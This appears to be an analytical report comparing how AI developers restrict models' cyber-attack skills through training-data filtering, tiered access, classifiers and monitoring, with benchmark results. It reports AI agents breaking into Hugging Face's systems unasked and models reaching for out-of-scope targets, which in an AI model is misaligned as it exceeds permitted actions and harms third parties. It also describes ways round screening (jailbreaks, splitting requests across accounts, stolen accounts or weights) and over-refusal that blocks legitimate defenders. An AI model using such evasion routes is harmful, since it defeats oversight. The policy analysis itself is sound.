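Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, a week before Qwen4-Max came out. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations that do security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

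Fable therefore has the same knowledge of attacks as Mythos. If a stranger asks Fable to turn the photo app's crash into a takeover, the safeguards should block the request. An approved penetration-testing firm can make the same request to Mythos and get an answer.

Anthropic did the same with the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In their system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic explains that it released one model in two forms because the model was so powerful. A blocked user may still get some help. The news site CyberScoop concluded that even if all of Fable 5's cybersecurity answers came from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, users would still get impressive, though not unique, dual-use skills.

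Anthropic matches its safeguards to each model's cyber skills. It judged Claude Sonnet 5 much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, so it gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's verification used to offer one level of access, and only to certain Opus and Sonnet models. Since 6 October it has had three tiers, which also cover Mythos models from version 5.1 onwards, according to *Real-time cyber safeguards*. Customers need a paid plan to apply. Under the earlier rules, applying for verification did not unlock activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, according to *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*.

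### Did Anthropic weaken Opus 4.7's cyber skills?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, a week after announcing that it would limit access to Mythos Preview. In the launch announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, Anthropic briefly mentioned that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training.

Anthropic said only that it had tried, without claiming success or describing its method. It could have filtered the pretraining data, left out certain reinforcement-learning tasks, or tried to suppress the skills after the model had learned them.

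Anthropic wanted to reduce cyber skills relative to the model's other skills, while Alibaba says it separated attack from defence within cybersecurity. If Opus 4.7 had become worse at both patching and exploiting flaws, the result would have met Anthropic's stated aim but not Alibaba's.

The result of Anthropic's efforts to limit cyber skills is ambiguous. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* summarizes the Opus 4.7 system card and describes the model as generally more capable than Opus 4.6 but similar in cybersecurity. If general progress normally improves attack skill, a flat cyber score could mean that Anthropic's efforts cancelled out the expected gain.

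However, the general improvement may have been too small to affect the cyber tests. Opus 4.6 almost never completed an exploit by itself, and a slightly better model might not have done so either. To measure the reduction's effect, Anthropic would need to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without it.

In addition to the reduction, Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 safeguards that detect and block risky requests. It tested them on that model before applying them to more capable ones.

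### Withholding attack practice from Opus 5

Anthropic avoided training Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, directly on offensive cyber tasks, according to SecurityWeek. Alibaba's claim could describe a similar approach, in which it dropped attack exercises from post-training. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic had avoided such training with Opus 4.8 too, and that Opus 5's cyber skills rose anyway as the model became more capable overall. In the system card, Anthropic also attributes those skills to general improvements in capability.

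Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5 on software from OSS-Fuzz, and Quartz gives the results:

| | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 79.4% | 80% |
| Challenges that ended in a working exploit | 4 | 13 |

This is close to what Alibaba wants, a model that finds flaws very well but seldom exploits them. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic describes the gap between finding and exploiting flaws as deliberate.

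But Opus 5 is also a cheaper and generally less capable model, and the arithmetic from the previous section can test whether this explains the gap. Suppose Opus 5 is slightly less reliable than Mythos 5 at every step, by the same factor each time. Over the steps needed to find a flaw, its success falls to 79.4/80 of Mythos 5's. Over the steps needed for an exploit, it falls to 4/13. The ratio between the two numbers of steps would then be:

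ln(4/13) / ln(79.4/80) ≈ 157

An exploit would have to take about 157 times as many steps as finding the flaw. That seems too many, so Opus 5 probably has a more specific weakness at exploits. The calculation is crude, though, because exploit steps may be harder than the others, 4 and 13 are small numbers, and both models may have found nearly every findable flaw in this test, which would hide a difference between them.

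Even a weakness specific to cyber tasks does not necessarily come from withheld training, since Mythos Preview became very good at exploits without explicit security training. Withholding attack practice alone is therefore unlikely to limit these skills for long.

Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion, because it also blocks exploit generation and penetration testing in Opus 5. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic also blocks scanning for vulnerabilities in binaries, which are compiled programs without their source code. Defenders need these scans when they check software bought from another company.

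### Why did OpenAI rate Astra "Critical"?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of cybersecurity risk, High and Critical, at which a model needs extra safeguards. A model rated High can remove obstacles that keep attackers from working at scale.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical, and a model needs to meet only one:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
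- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Both conditions concern what the model can do, regardless of where it got the skill, so a developer that filtered its training data would still have to test the finished model against them.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then in development. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are rated High.

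The strongest evidence comes from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes tests that OpenAI's own experts supervised. The experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. Astra had web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts could intervene for safety but couldn't suggest ideas.

Astra had a working exploit after 29 hours, but the browser version it targeted turned out to lack some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. In a similar test on an operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into greater control of the machine in less than 12 hours.

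The outside evidence is weaker on whether Astra can breach hardened targets, which matters most for the rating. Irregular found Astra a much better attacker than GPT-5.6 Sol but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's own tests because the company withheld the names of the products it tested. It had good reason to, since the products may still be vulnerable.

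### How does OpenAI screen requests?

In describing Astra's training data, OpenAI mentions filtering to reduce personal information but not removing attack material. Its main safeguards apply when someone uses the model.

Astra's refusal training should make it decline if a stranger asks it to build the photo exploit. OpenAI tested this training with its other safeguards turned off, using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

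A fast classifier also checks whether each conversation concerns cybersecurity or biology. If so, a slower model checks the content against OpenAI's rules and blocks high-risk answers. For riskier uses, other classifiers monitor patterns in Astra's internal activity as it writes. If they predict harmful text, the system pauses the answer until a separate check has finished.

Users without special approval can't get help with large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities, or with exploits that chain several flaws. OpenAI can make the model more cautious for accounts that look risky, and can suspend those accounts in serious cases.

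An attacker may also split a forbidden project into harmless-looking requests and spread them over several accounts, a pattern that a check on one message could easily miss. OpenAI lists this among the threats it plans for and says it now uses more context when it monitors high-risk users.

OpenAI hired four private organisations to look for jailbreaks, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. But OpenAI's own search found new techniques that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company then added protections against them. One measured part of its automated testing used computing equivalent to about 200,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor. Screening needs continuing work because each new jailbreak can give someone access to skills that are still in the model.

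### Who gets the full skill from OpenAI?

OpenAI runs an access programme called Daybreak, or Trusted Access for Cyber. Daybreak Blue is for ordinary defensive work, such as reviewing code and testing patches, while Daybreak Red covers exploit development and penetration testing. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* reports OpenAI's figure of 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces.

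An individual who wants Blue must have a paid plan, verify their identity and use a physical security key to protect the account. Only organisations can apply for Red. Approved users may work only on systems that they own or have permission to test, and they can't build Daybreak into a product for their own customers, according to OpenAI. Its help page shows which models each tier affects:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
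|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI developed its Cyber models in almost the opposite way to what Alibaba describes. It further trained GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, to find unknown flaws, develop exploit chains and refuse fewer requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the resulting model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0 per cent of a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent, or 2.0 per cent with Blue access.

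Most of that difference probably comes from how often each model refuses, because the extra training had mixed effects on skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym. On the harder ExploitBench, Sol did better under the standard limit of 300 turns, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit. Sol also did better on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributes that result to the Cyber model sometimes writing shorter reports.

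If adding attack training to a strong model helps on only some tests, leaving it out may also have a limited effect. But this is weak evidence about Qwen4-Max, because GPT-5.6 Sol may already have learned much of the same material.

### What do blocked requests cost defenders?

OpenAI has published figures for how much security work its models complete with and without Blue's looser safeguards. The "proof-of-concept exploits" in the table do more than cause a crash, since defenders use them to check whether a flaw is exploitable. Red-teaming means testing a system's defences by attacking it with permission.

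| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Out of 1,000 tasks like those in the first row, Astra would complete 24 with standard safeguards and 920 with Blue's. OpenAI restricts most of this work on purpose, so the difference doesn't measure how often safeguards block requests by mistake, but a penetration tester loses the same help whether the block was deliberate or mistaken.

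According to the help page, Astra now has standard safeguards under Blue, so the last column doesn't describe what Blue customers get. Those customers can switch to GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, but both are less capable.

OpenAI reports that Blue raises the completion rate for finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities to 100 per cent for both models, so the standard safeguards must also stop some of this work. Alibaba says it wants to preserve these skills.

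OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt work unrelated to security, including long tasks carried out by agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If this happens in ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If it happens through the API, which developers use to connect the model to other software, the task stops.

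Long tasks are more exposed because they pass more checks. Suppose a monitor checks a task 200 times and has a one in 2,000 chance of stopping it wrongly each time. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful stop is:

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent

Even a very accurate monitor could then interrupt almost one in ten long tasks. This example uses invented numbers, but it illustrates why a per-message error rate would understate the disruption to someone who leaves an agent searching a large program overnight.

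The most direct published measure of wrongly blocked requests comes from biology. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the requests they should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they also refused 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, up from about 1 per cent. The rates for cyber requests could be quite different, because defensive and offensive requests often look alike.

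Most of the evidence about Anthropic is anecdotal. CyberScoop reported that the company admitted Fable 5's safeguards were stricter than ideal and sometimes blocked harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, users without special access can look for flaws in their own source code, but the company's classifiers may interrupt them when they analyse malware or check whether an exploit works.

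In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and getting approval for dual-use work a few days after applying. That delay is tolerable for planned research, but in an emergency like PHP2Shell, a defender without approval could be blocked during the most important days.

Approval can also depend on how a customer accesses the model. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security software complained that most of their prompts to Opus 4.8 were blocked. Anthropic referred the developer to Cursor, which replied that it was still working on verification and would offer it to large customers first. Small security firms may therefore have less access than large ones, even when their work is just as legitimate.

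### Google's warning threshold and patching tools

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google takes precautions. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the cyber uplift level if it would help people carry out high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional harm.

Google also sets a lower alert threshold, meant to warn it before a model reaches the critical level. In November 2025, it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift but not the critical level. That result predates Gemini 4, so it can't show how dangerous newer models are or how well their safeguards work.

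Google also uses AI directly for defence. Its Big Sleep agent searches for unknown vulnerabilities, and its CodeMender agent writes patches. By the time Google announced CodeMender in October 2025, the agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and human researchers reviewed each patch before submitting it.

This arrangement gives defenders some of the benefit of a dual-use skill without giving them the skill itself. The photo app's makers would receive a patch without needing access to a model that could write the exploit. The arrangement works less well for a penetration tester, who needs to attack a particular company's systems and can't wait for Google to choose them.

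### Access rules compared with filtering

Access rules let approved defenders use a model's full cyber skills, and OpenAI can loosen the rules if they block too much patching. Alibaba can't correct an overly broad data filter as easily.

Filtering has the advantage when screening fails. OpenAI worries about criminals taking over the accounts of approved users, which is why it requires hardware keys from individuals. With many approved customers, even a small risk for each becomes a large one overall. If each of 2,000 organisations had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of letting an attacker use its account, and these events were independent, the chance of at least one such breach in a year would be:

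1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86 per cent

The risk figure is invented. A stolen account is useful only until somebody notices, and monitoring would continue in the meantime. Stealing the weights would be much worse, because the thief would escape both OpenAI's classifiers and its monitoring. OpenAI now encrypts Astra's saved versions and limits who can access them. If the stolen model were a filtered one, the thief would also have to supply the material removed from its training data.

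Access rules also don't protect against a model that misuses its own skills. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. OpenAI later built a simulation with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to reach them in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

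OpenAI now monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, but concedes that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. A model with weaker attack skills would be less dangerous during that delay, whoever was using it.

All these advantages depend on filtering removing the skill. In one ExploitBench attempt, OpenAI gave Astra the description and patch for a flaw from 2023, which Astra couldn't exploit. It then recalled a different flaw, published in 2024, and used that one to take control. Filtering the published material out of its training data would probably have prevented this. But filtering might not stop a model from exploiting flaws it finds itself. In OpenAI's test on newer flaws, mentioned in the previous section, Astra found and used two that nobody had reported.

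Access rules therefore seem a better main safeguard than filtering for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. They preserve more defensive skill and still offer protection if the model can infer what the filter removed. Filtering matters more for a downloadable model such as Qwen4-35B-A3B.

A developer could also combine the two by filtering the model it offers to everyone, then training a separate version on the removed material for approved defenders, much as OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on top of a general model. The removable modules that Roland and colleagues tested would serve the same purpose with a single training run. Either way, the developer would still have to screen customers and guard the more dangerous version, but a thief who stole only the public version would get a model with weaker offensive skills.

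## How do other Chinese developers, and Alibaba's own security team, treat attack skills?

Two months before Alibaba announced that it had removed attack data from Qwen4-Max, its security researchers topped the CyberGym leaderboard with a specialised model, XekRung-27B. They had trained an earlier version partly on exploits. Other Chinese teams have also been improving their models' attack skills, and some of those models have open weights.

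### How Alibaba trained XekRung

According to Sina's *中国模型首登CyberGym榜首！阿里自研AI安全模型实现“小强”突破* (2026), XekRung-27B reproduced 88.9 per cent of CyberGym's flaws. The next four models came from Google (86.3 per cent), OpenAI (85.6), Z.ai (84.5) and DeepSeek (83.3). CyberGym ranks models separately from complete agent systems. Every entry on the model list uses a general-purpose harness without outside tools or databases, so the score depends mostly on the model.

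XekRung-27B is small for such a result. Alibaba's Security AGI Lab started from Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. Alibaba says the other models on the list are 27 to 370 times that size, which would put the largest at about 10 trillion parameters. That figure is presumably an estimate, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally publish the sizes of their models.

The lab described its training methods in April in the *XekRung Technical Report* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026). The report's results are for an 8-billion-parameter version built on an older Qwen model, so the lab may have trained the 27-billion-parameter version differently.

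Zeng and colleagues first continued the older model's pretraining with 5 billion tokens of security text and code, including researchers' write-ups, records from Alibaba's own security products, server logs, patches and proof-of-concept exploits. They grouped documents about the same flaw, so a single training sequence might contain the photo app's CVE entry, the code that triggers the flaw and a report on attacks that exploited it. A filter for offensive material would remove documents from many of these groups.

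The model then learned from about 300,000 example answers and went through reinforcement learning on about 120,000 tasks, 70 per cent of them about security. The tasks included capture-the-flag exercises and simulated contests between attackers and defenders.

The lab also describes setting two models against each other. The attacking model earns a reward only if its exploit works in a sealed test environment, and the defending model earns one only if its patch stops the attack without breaking the software. As the attacker gets better at taking over the photo app, the defender has to write better patches.

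This method gives a developer a reason to keep attack data, because the defending model learns little from a weak attacker. But a developer could in principle release only the defender, and so get some of the benefit of attack data without giving users an attacking model. XekRung isn't a test of that idea, because its own training also included attack exercises.

On 15 security tests, the 8-billion-parameter version of XekRung averaged 81.0 per cent, compared with 72.0 for the model it started from. Its average on 35 general tests fell slightly, from 73.3 to 72.5. Most of the security tests are multiple-choice. None of them requires a working exploit, and neither does CyberGym, so these results don't show how well XekRung can attack.

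It is also unclear who can use it. Sina reports that the lab's head, Huang Longtao, promised that Alibaba will open its latest security technology to society through various services. Neither Sina nor Zeng and colleagues give terms of access or mention downloadable weights.

### Is Alibaba separating its general and security models?

Alibaba may be putting less attack knowledge in its general models and more in specialised ones for security staff. OpenAI has a similar arrangement with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber. But Alibaba isn't known to have described its own models this way, and the evidence for this inference is thin.

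XekRung was under way at least six months before Qwen4-Max came out. Zeng and colleagues argue that general models lack depth in security, and that companies often can't send vulnerability reports and incident logs to a model on somebody else's servers. They wanted a small model that a company could run on its own machines, and they don't give making Alibaba's general models safer as a reason for building it.

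A division like this also gives little protection unless the developer controls access to the specialised model, as OpenAI does. If Alibaba offered XekRung to anyone with an account, an attacker could use it instead of Qwen4-Max.

Others could still build a model like XekRung-27B, because its starting point, Qwen3.8-27B, is public. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that the licence lets anyone modify and redistribute Qwen3.8-27B, including commercially. An outsider would lack the records from Alibaba's security products but could follow much of the published method with other data.

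### How good is GLM-5.3 at attacking?

Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company calls the model's cyber skill "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than expected during post-training. However, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

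The two accounts are compatible if Z.ai trained the model to find flaws and it became better at exploiting them as a side effect. That would be some of the best evidence so far that training a model on defensive tasks also makes it better at attacking. But it is unclear from either account whether the training tasks included exploits.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from post-training. Z.ai published these results for its own models and several rivals. The ExploitGym column shows how many of 869 tasks each model completed, with up to six hours per task.

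| Model | CyberGym | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 39 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 80.0% | 70 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 78.5% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 120 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 293 |

Post-training more than tripled GLM-5.3's number of exploits, while its CyberGym score rose by only about 7 points. If Alibaba dropped attack exercises from post-training, it may have given up a lot of attack skill. But GLM-5.3 also became much better at programming in general, which may explain part of the increase in exploits.

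The result for Qwen3.8-Max matters more for judging Alibaba's claim. Z.ai left one model's ExploitGym cell blank, and its notes suggest that the missing model is DeepSeek's, so the score of 26 would be Qwen3.8-Max's. If so, Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's previous flagship, was about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 at confirming flaws but completed only 3 per cent of the exploit tasks, compared with 14 per cent for Opus 4.8.

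So Qwen3.8-Max already had the balance of skills that Alibaba says it wanted for Qwen4-Max, though Alibaba isn't known to have removed attack material from the earlier model's training data. Qwen3.8-Max's low ExploitGym score may partly reflect refusals, which count as failures, or the model may have been worse at long and difficult tasks. A low score for Qwen4-Max would therefore be weak evidence that removing the data had worked, because its predecessor also scored low.

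### Z.ai's case for open weights

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's attack skill, while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay open weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious requests and limited its sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners.

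Those limits stopped working outside Z.ai's own services once it published the weights. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the lasting registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai acknowledged that it can't control how people modify or use the published model. The model card later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month. Some of those were probably repeated or automated, but there were still far too many for Z.ai to recall the model.

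Z.ai justified the release by arguing that the open world needs "an open shield" as well as open attack surfaces. It published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Axios reports that Z.ai rated more than 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. The company also started a programme that lets open-source maintainers have a GLM model scan their code.

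The ledger supports the claim that these models help defenders, but it doesn't show that defenders need the weights. Z.ai could run the same scans on its own servers and send the results to maintainers, much as Google does with its patching agent. Finding flaws also doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes them, and the maintainers may have no more time for that than before.

Hugging Face's experience is better evidence for open weights. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The company tried to investigate the breach with American models, but their guardrails blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. A company in that position may need a model immediately and may not want to send records of the attack to an outside provider.

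The same openness helps attackers. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping agents develop exploits. It judged the model's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers worried the model made advanced hacking skills much cheaper and easier to get.

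Looser safeguards probably helped Hugging Face get its answers, but they would also help a criminal with an exploit. Filtering the training data wouldn't necessarily resolve this conflict. If Z.ai had removed material on attacks, GLM-5.2 might still have examined the breach but been less able to identify what the intruders had done.

### MopMonk: training a DeepSeek model to exploit flaws

The Chinese team MopMonk AI released MopMonk-DS-1.0-Preview on 27 November 2026, eleven days after Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max. The team took a model that could find flaws and trained it to exploit them, a goal almost opposite to Alibaba's.

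MopMonk's starting point was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model that completed 132 of the 869 ExploitGym tasks. After MopMonk's training, it completed 211, or 24.3 per cent, according to the technology outlet Jiqizhixin in *国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！跨越从发现到利用漏洞的天堑* (2026). That is about 60 per cent more than before. GPT-6 Astra, which leads the test, completed 368.

Repair skill improved much less. On a test of finding and fixing flaws in real programs, the score rose from 57.6 to 62.0 per cent, a relative gain of about 8 per cent. If specialised training can raise attack skill much more than repair skill, leaving it out might reduce attack skill without much harm to repair skill. Among the recent Chinese models, this is the most encouraging evidence for Alibaba's approach.

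MopMonk's explanation for failed exploits also gives filtering some support. The team attributes many failures to gaps in the model's knowledge of particular systems rather than to poor reasoning, so it built expert knowledge into the training examples. If missing facts often stop a capable model, withholding those facts should too.

But training may not account for all of the extra 79 tasks, because MopMonk also gave the finished model a reference library to consult while it worked. A user could connect a similar library to a filtered model. Three weeks earlier, the same team had entered an agent system that completed 226 tasks, more than the specially trained model did. Jiqizhixin attributes that result mainly to the engineering of the software around the model.

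MopMonk keeps its model closed. Only authorised users can reach it, through servers that the team controls, and each session limits how much the model can write and how often it can respond. These rules resemble OpenAI's more than Z.ai's, but they apply only to MopMonk's version. Anyone can still download the DeepSeek model and train it for the same purpose.

The team says defenders need such a model because they are overwhelmed by warnings. Jiqizhixin says that usually less than 5 per cent of flagged problems are dangerous and exploitable, and argues that only a working attack can reliably identify them. The PHP case illustrated the same need for exploits, but here the argument comes from a team with a model to promote.

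### Moonshot, DeepSeek and Tencent

More is publicly known about the cyber skills of other Chinese models than about how their developers treat attack data. In Z.ai's comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 80.0 per cent on CyberGym and DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored 83.3 per cent, but the comparison doesn't cover either company's training data or safeguards.

Tencent's security laboratory has published results for Xuanwu Atuin AI, a system in which several specialised agents look for flaws, build evidence that the flaws can be exploited and check one another's work. The results show how much an outside company can add to an open-weight model, but they don't indicate how Tencent treats attack data in its own models, because the system ran on Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

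Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reports that the company's system solved 84.0 per cent of the CyberGym tasks with GLM-5.1. Z.ai had measured 68.7 per cent for the same model in a general-purpose harness. The 15.3-point difference came from the software around the model. When Tencent switched to the newer GLM-5.2, its score rose only to 84.8 per cent, according to the same paper, although the model alone had improved by 8.5 points.

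The Chinese security company NSFOCUS reports an even higher score, 95.02 per cent, for an agent it built on GLM-5.3. It attributes the result to workflows based on its experience of attack and defence. These systems confirm flaws, and the same method may work less well for exploits. But a developer that tests its model only without such workflows could underestimate what others will later do with it.

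### What would a filter have to withstand?

A data filter on an open-weight model has to hold up against all the methods that Z.ai, MopMonk, Tencent and NSFOCUS used to improve their models. Users can add post-training, as Z.ai did, or further pretraining on security text, as Alibaba's own lab did. They can also leave the model unchanged and build better tools and a reference library around it. None of these teams started with a model known to have had attack material filtered out of its training data, so their results don't show how much of the missing skill they could have restored.

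The computing would not be much of an obstacle. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token. Qwen4-35B-A3B, the first open Qwen4 model, has about 3 billion active parameters. If someone trained it on as much security material as Zeng and colleagues used, the calculation would be:

6 × 3 billion × 5 billion = 9 × 10¹⁹ operations

At an assumed but realistic sustained speed of 200 trillion operations a second, one graphics processor could do this in about 125 hours. In practice the work would need several processors, mainly for their memory, but a small company or a well-funded criminal group could still afford it.

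The practice exercises would be harder to replace. Jiqizhixin reports that building a realistic target for a model to attack takes a lot of time and money, so MopMonk made many variations of the ones it had. A filter that forces an attacker to build such exercises may do more good than one that only makes them collect text. That depends on whether anyone has already published a good set. ExploitGym's tasks are an obvious first candidate.

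Alibaba's decision also matters less if attackers can download a stronger model from another developer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimates how far open models trail the best closed ones. If that gap held, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills around March or April 2027. If Alibaba's filter delayed its own open models by a further 4.7 months, as in the earlier example where filtering halved the length of task a model could complete, Qwen would be almost a year behind. An attacker who used an unfiltered rival would still be only six or seven months behind.

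Filtering would therefore protect the public much better if all the leading open-weight developers did it. If only Alibaba did, it would mostly affect people who have a reason to choose Qwen, such as needing a small model. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and needs a powerful server, while Alibaba says a compressed version of Qwen3.8-27B can run on a laptop. If small Qwen4 models are among the best that fit on ordinary computers, filtering their training data would limit what an attacker can do with cheap hardware and no internet connection.

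It would also affect the defenders who most need a local model. Zeng and colleagues built XekRung for organisations that can't send sensitive records elsewhere, and they might want to run a small Qwen4 model for the same reason. A poorly designed filter could leave these organisations with a model that can fix the flaw in the photo app but can't tell from the app's logs how an intruder used it.

Whether Alibaba also removed attack data from its small models is still unknown. The case for removing it is stronger for them than for Qwen4-Max, because Alibaba can't screen requests to a downloaded copy. If Alibaba left the data in Qwen4-35B-A3B, removing it from a later model wouldn't affect the copies people already have.

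### Five developers compared

The table compares Alibaba's approach with those of Z.ai and the three American companies. "Full skill" means the strongest attack skill each company offers or uses.

| Developer | What is limited | Who gets the full skill | What evidence is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Attack-related training data for Qwen4-Max, whose weights are also closed | Unclear: XekRung may be the stronger attacker, but its terms of access are unknown | One-sentence press accounts of the removal, such as Stan's, and a CyberGym score for XekRung |
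| Anthropic | Requests to Fable models, and attack practice in the training of Opus 5 | Organisations approved for Mythos models | System cards, exploit results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5, and British government tests of Mythos Preview |
| OpenAI | Requests, through refusal training, classifiers and account checks | Organisations approved for Daybreak Red, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | System card, task completion rates with and without special access, and tests by Irregular and the British government |
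| Google | Models that reach its critical capability level, which require extra precautions | Google's own agents find and patch flaws for others | A threshold result for Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, and 72 patches contributed by October 2025 |
| Z.ai | Exploit features on its own service, and GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks | Vetted partners at first, then anyone able to run and modify the weights | CyberGym, ExploitGym and ExploitBench scores, a ledger of 2,436 flaws, and CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 |

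## What can outsiders check about Alibaba's claim?

By early December 2026, three weeks after the launch, only one outside test of Qwen4-Max's attack skills was publicly known. It shows that Qwen4-Max can carry out complete attacks, but it wasn't designed to examine the data removal.

### Nine successful attacks

BB Arena runs AI models as agents against 100 practice websites and APIs that contain the kinds of flaws found in real ones. The agents get no source code or hints, and BB Arena keeps the sites private so that no model can have trained on them. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, updated on 25 November, divides each attack into four stages. An agent solves a site only if it completes all four and the site's own checking program confirms it.

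Qwen4-Max solved nine sites and never refused. BB Arena ranked 20 models, and the table shows the results for Qwen4-Max and five others.

| Model | Sites solved, of 100 | Stages completed, of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22 | 178 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 168 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12 | 132 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 129 |
| Qwen4-Max | 9 | 132 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 115 |

This contradicts the strongest claim in the press, Maldonado's statement that the filtering takes away offensive capabilities. Alibaba may have weakened those capabilities, but it didn't remove them. The lack of refusals also suggests that Alibaba's safeguards against cybercrime don't stop an agent from attacking practice sites. They may work better when a user asks for ransomware or when the target is clearly real.

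Qwen4-Max completed as many stages as Kimi K3.1 Pro but solved three fewer sites. A model that breaks in easily but lacks the techniques for later stages would produce that pattern, and so would luck. If we treat the two results as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is:

√[(0.09 × 0.91 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 100] ≈ 4.3 percentage points

The ranking doesn't include Qwen3.8-Max, so we can't tell whether Alibaba's flagship got better or worse at these attacks. BB Arena also set no patching tasks, so it didn't test the defensive half of Alibaba's claim. BB Arena sells practice sites for training AI models, so it has an interest in showing that models still need a lot of training.

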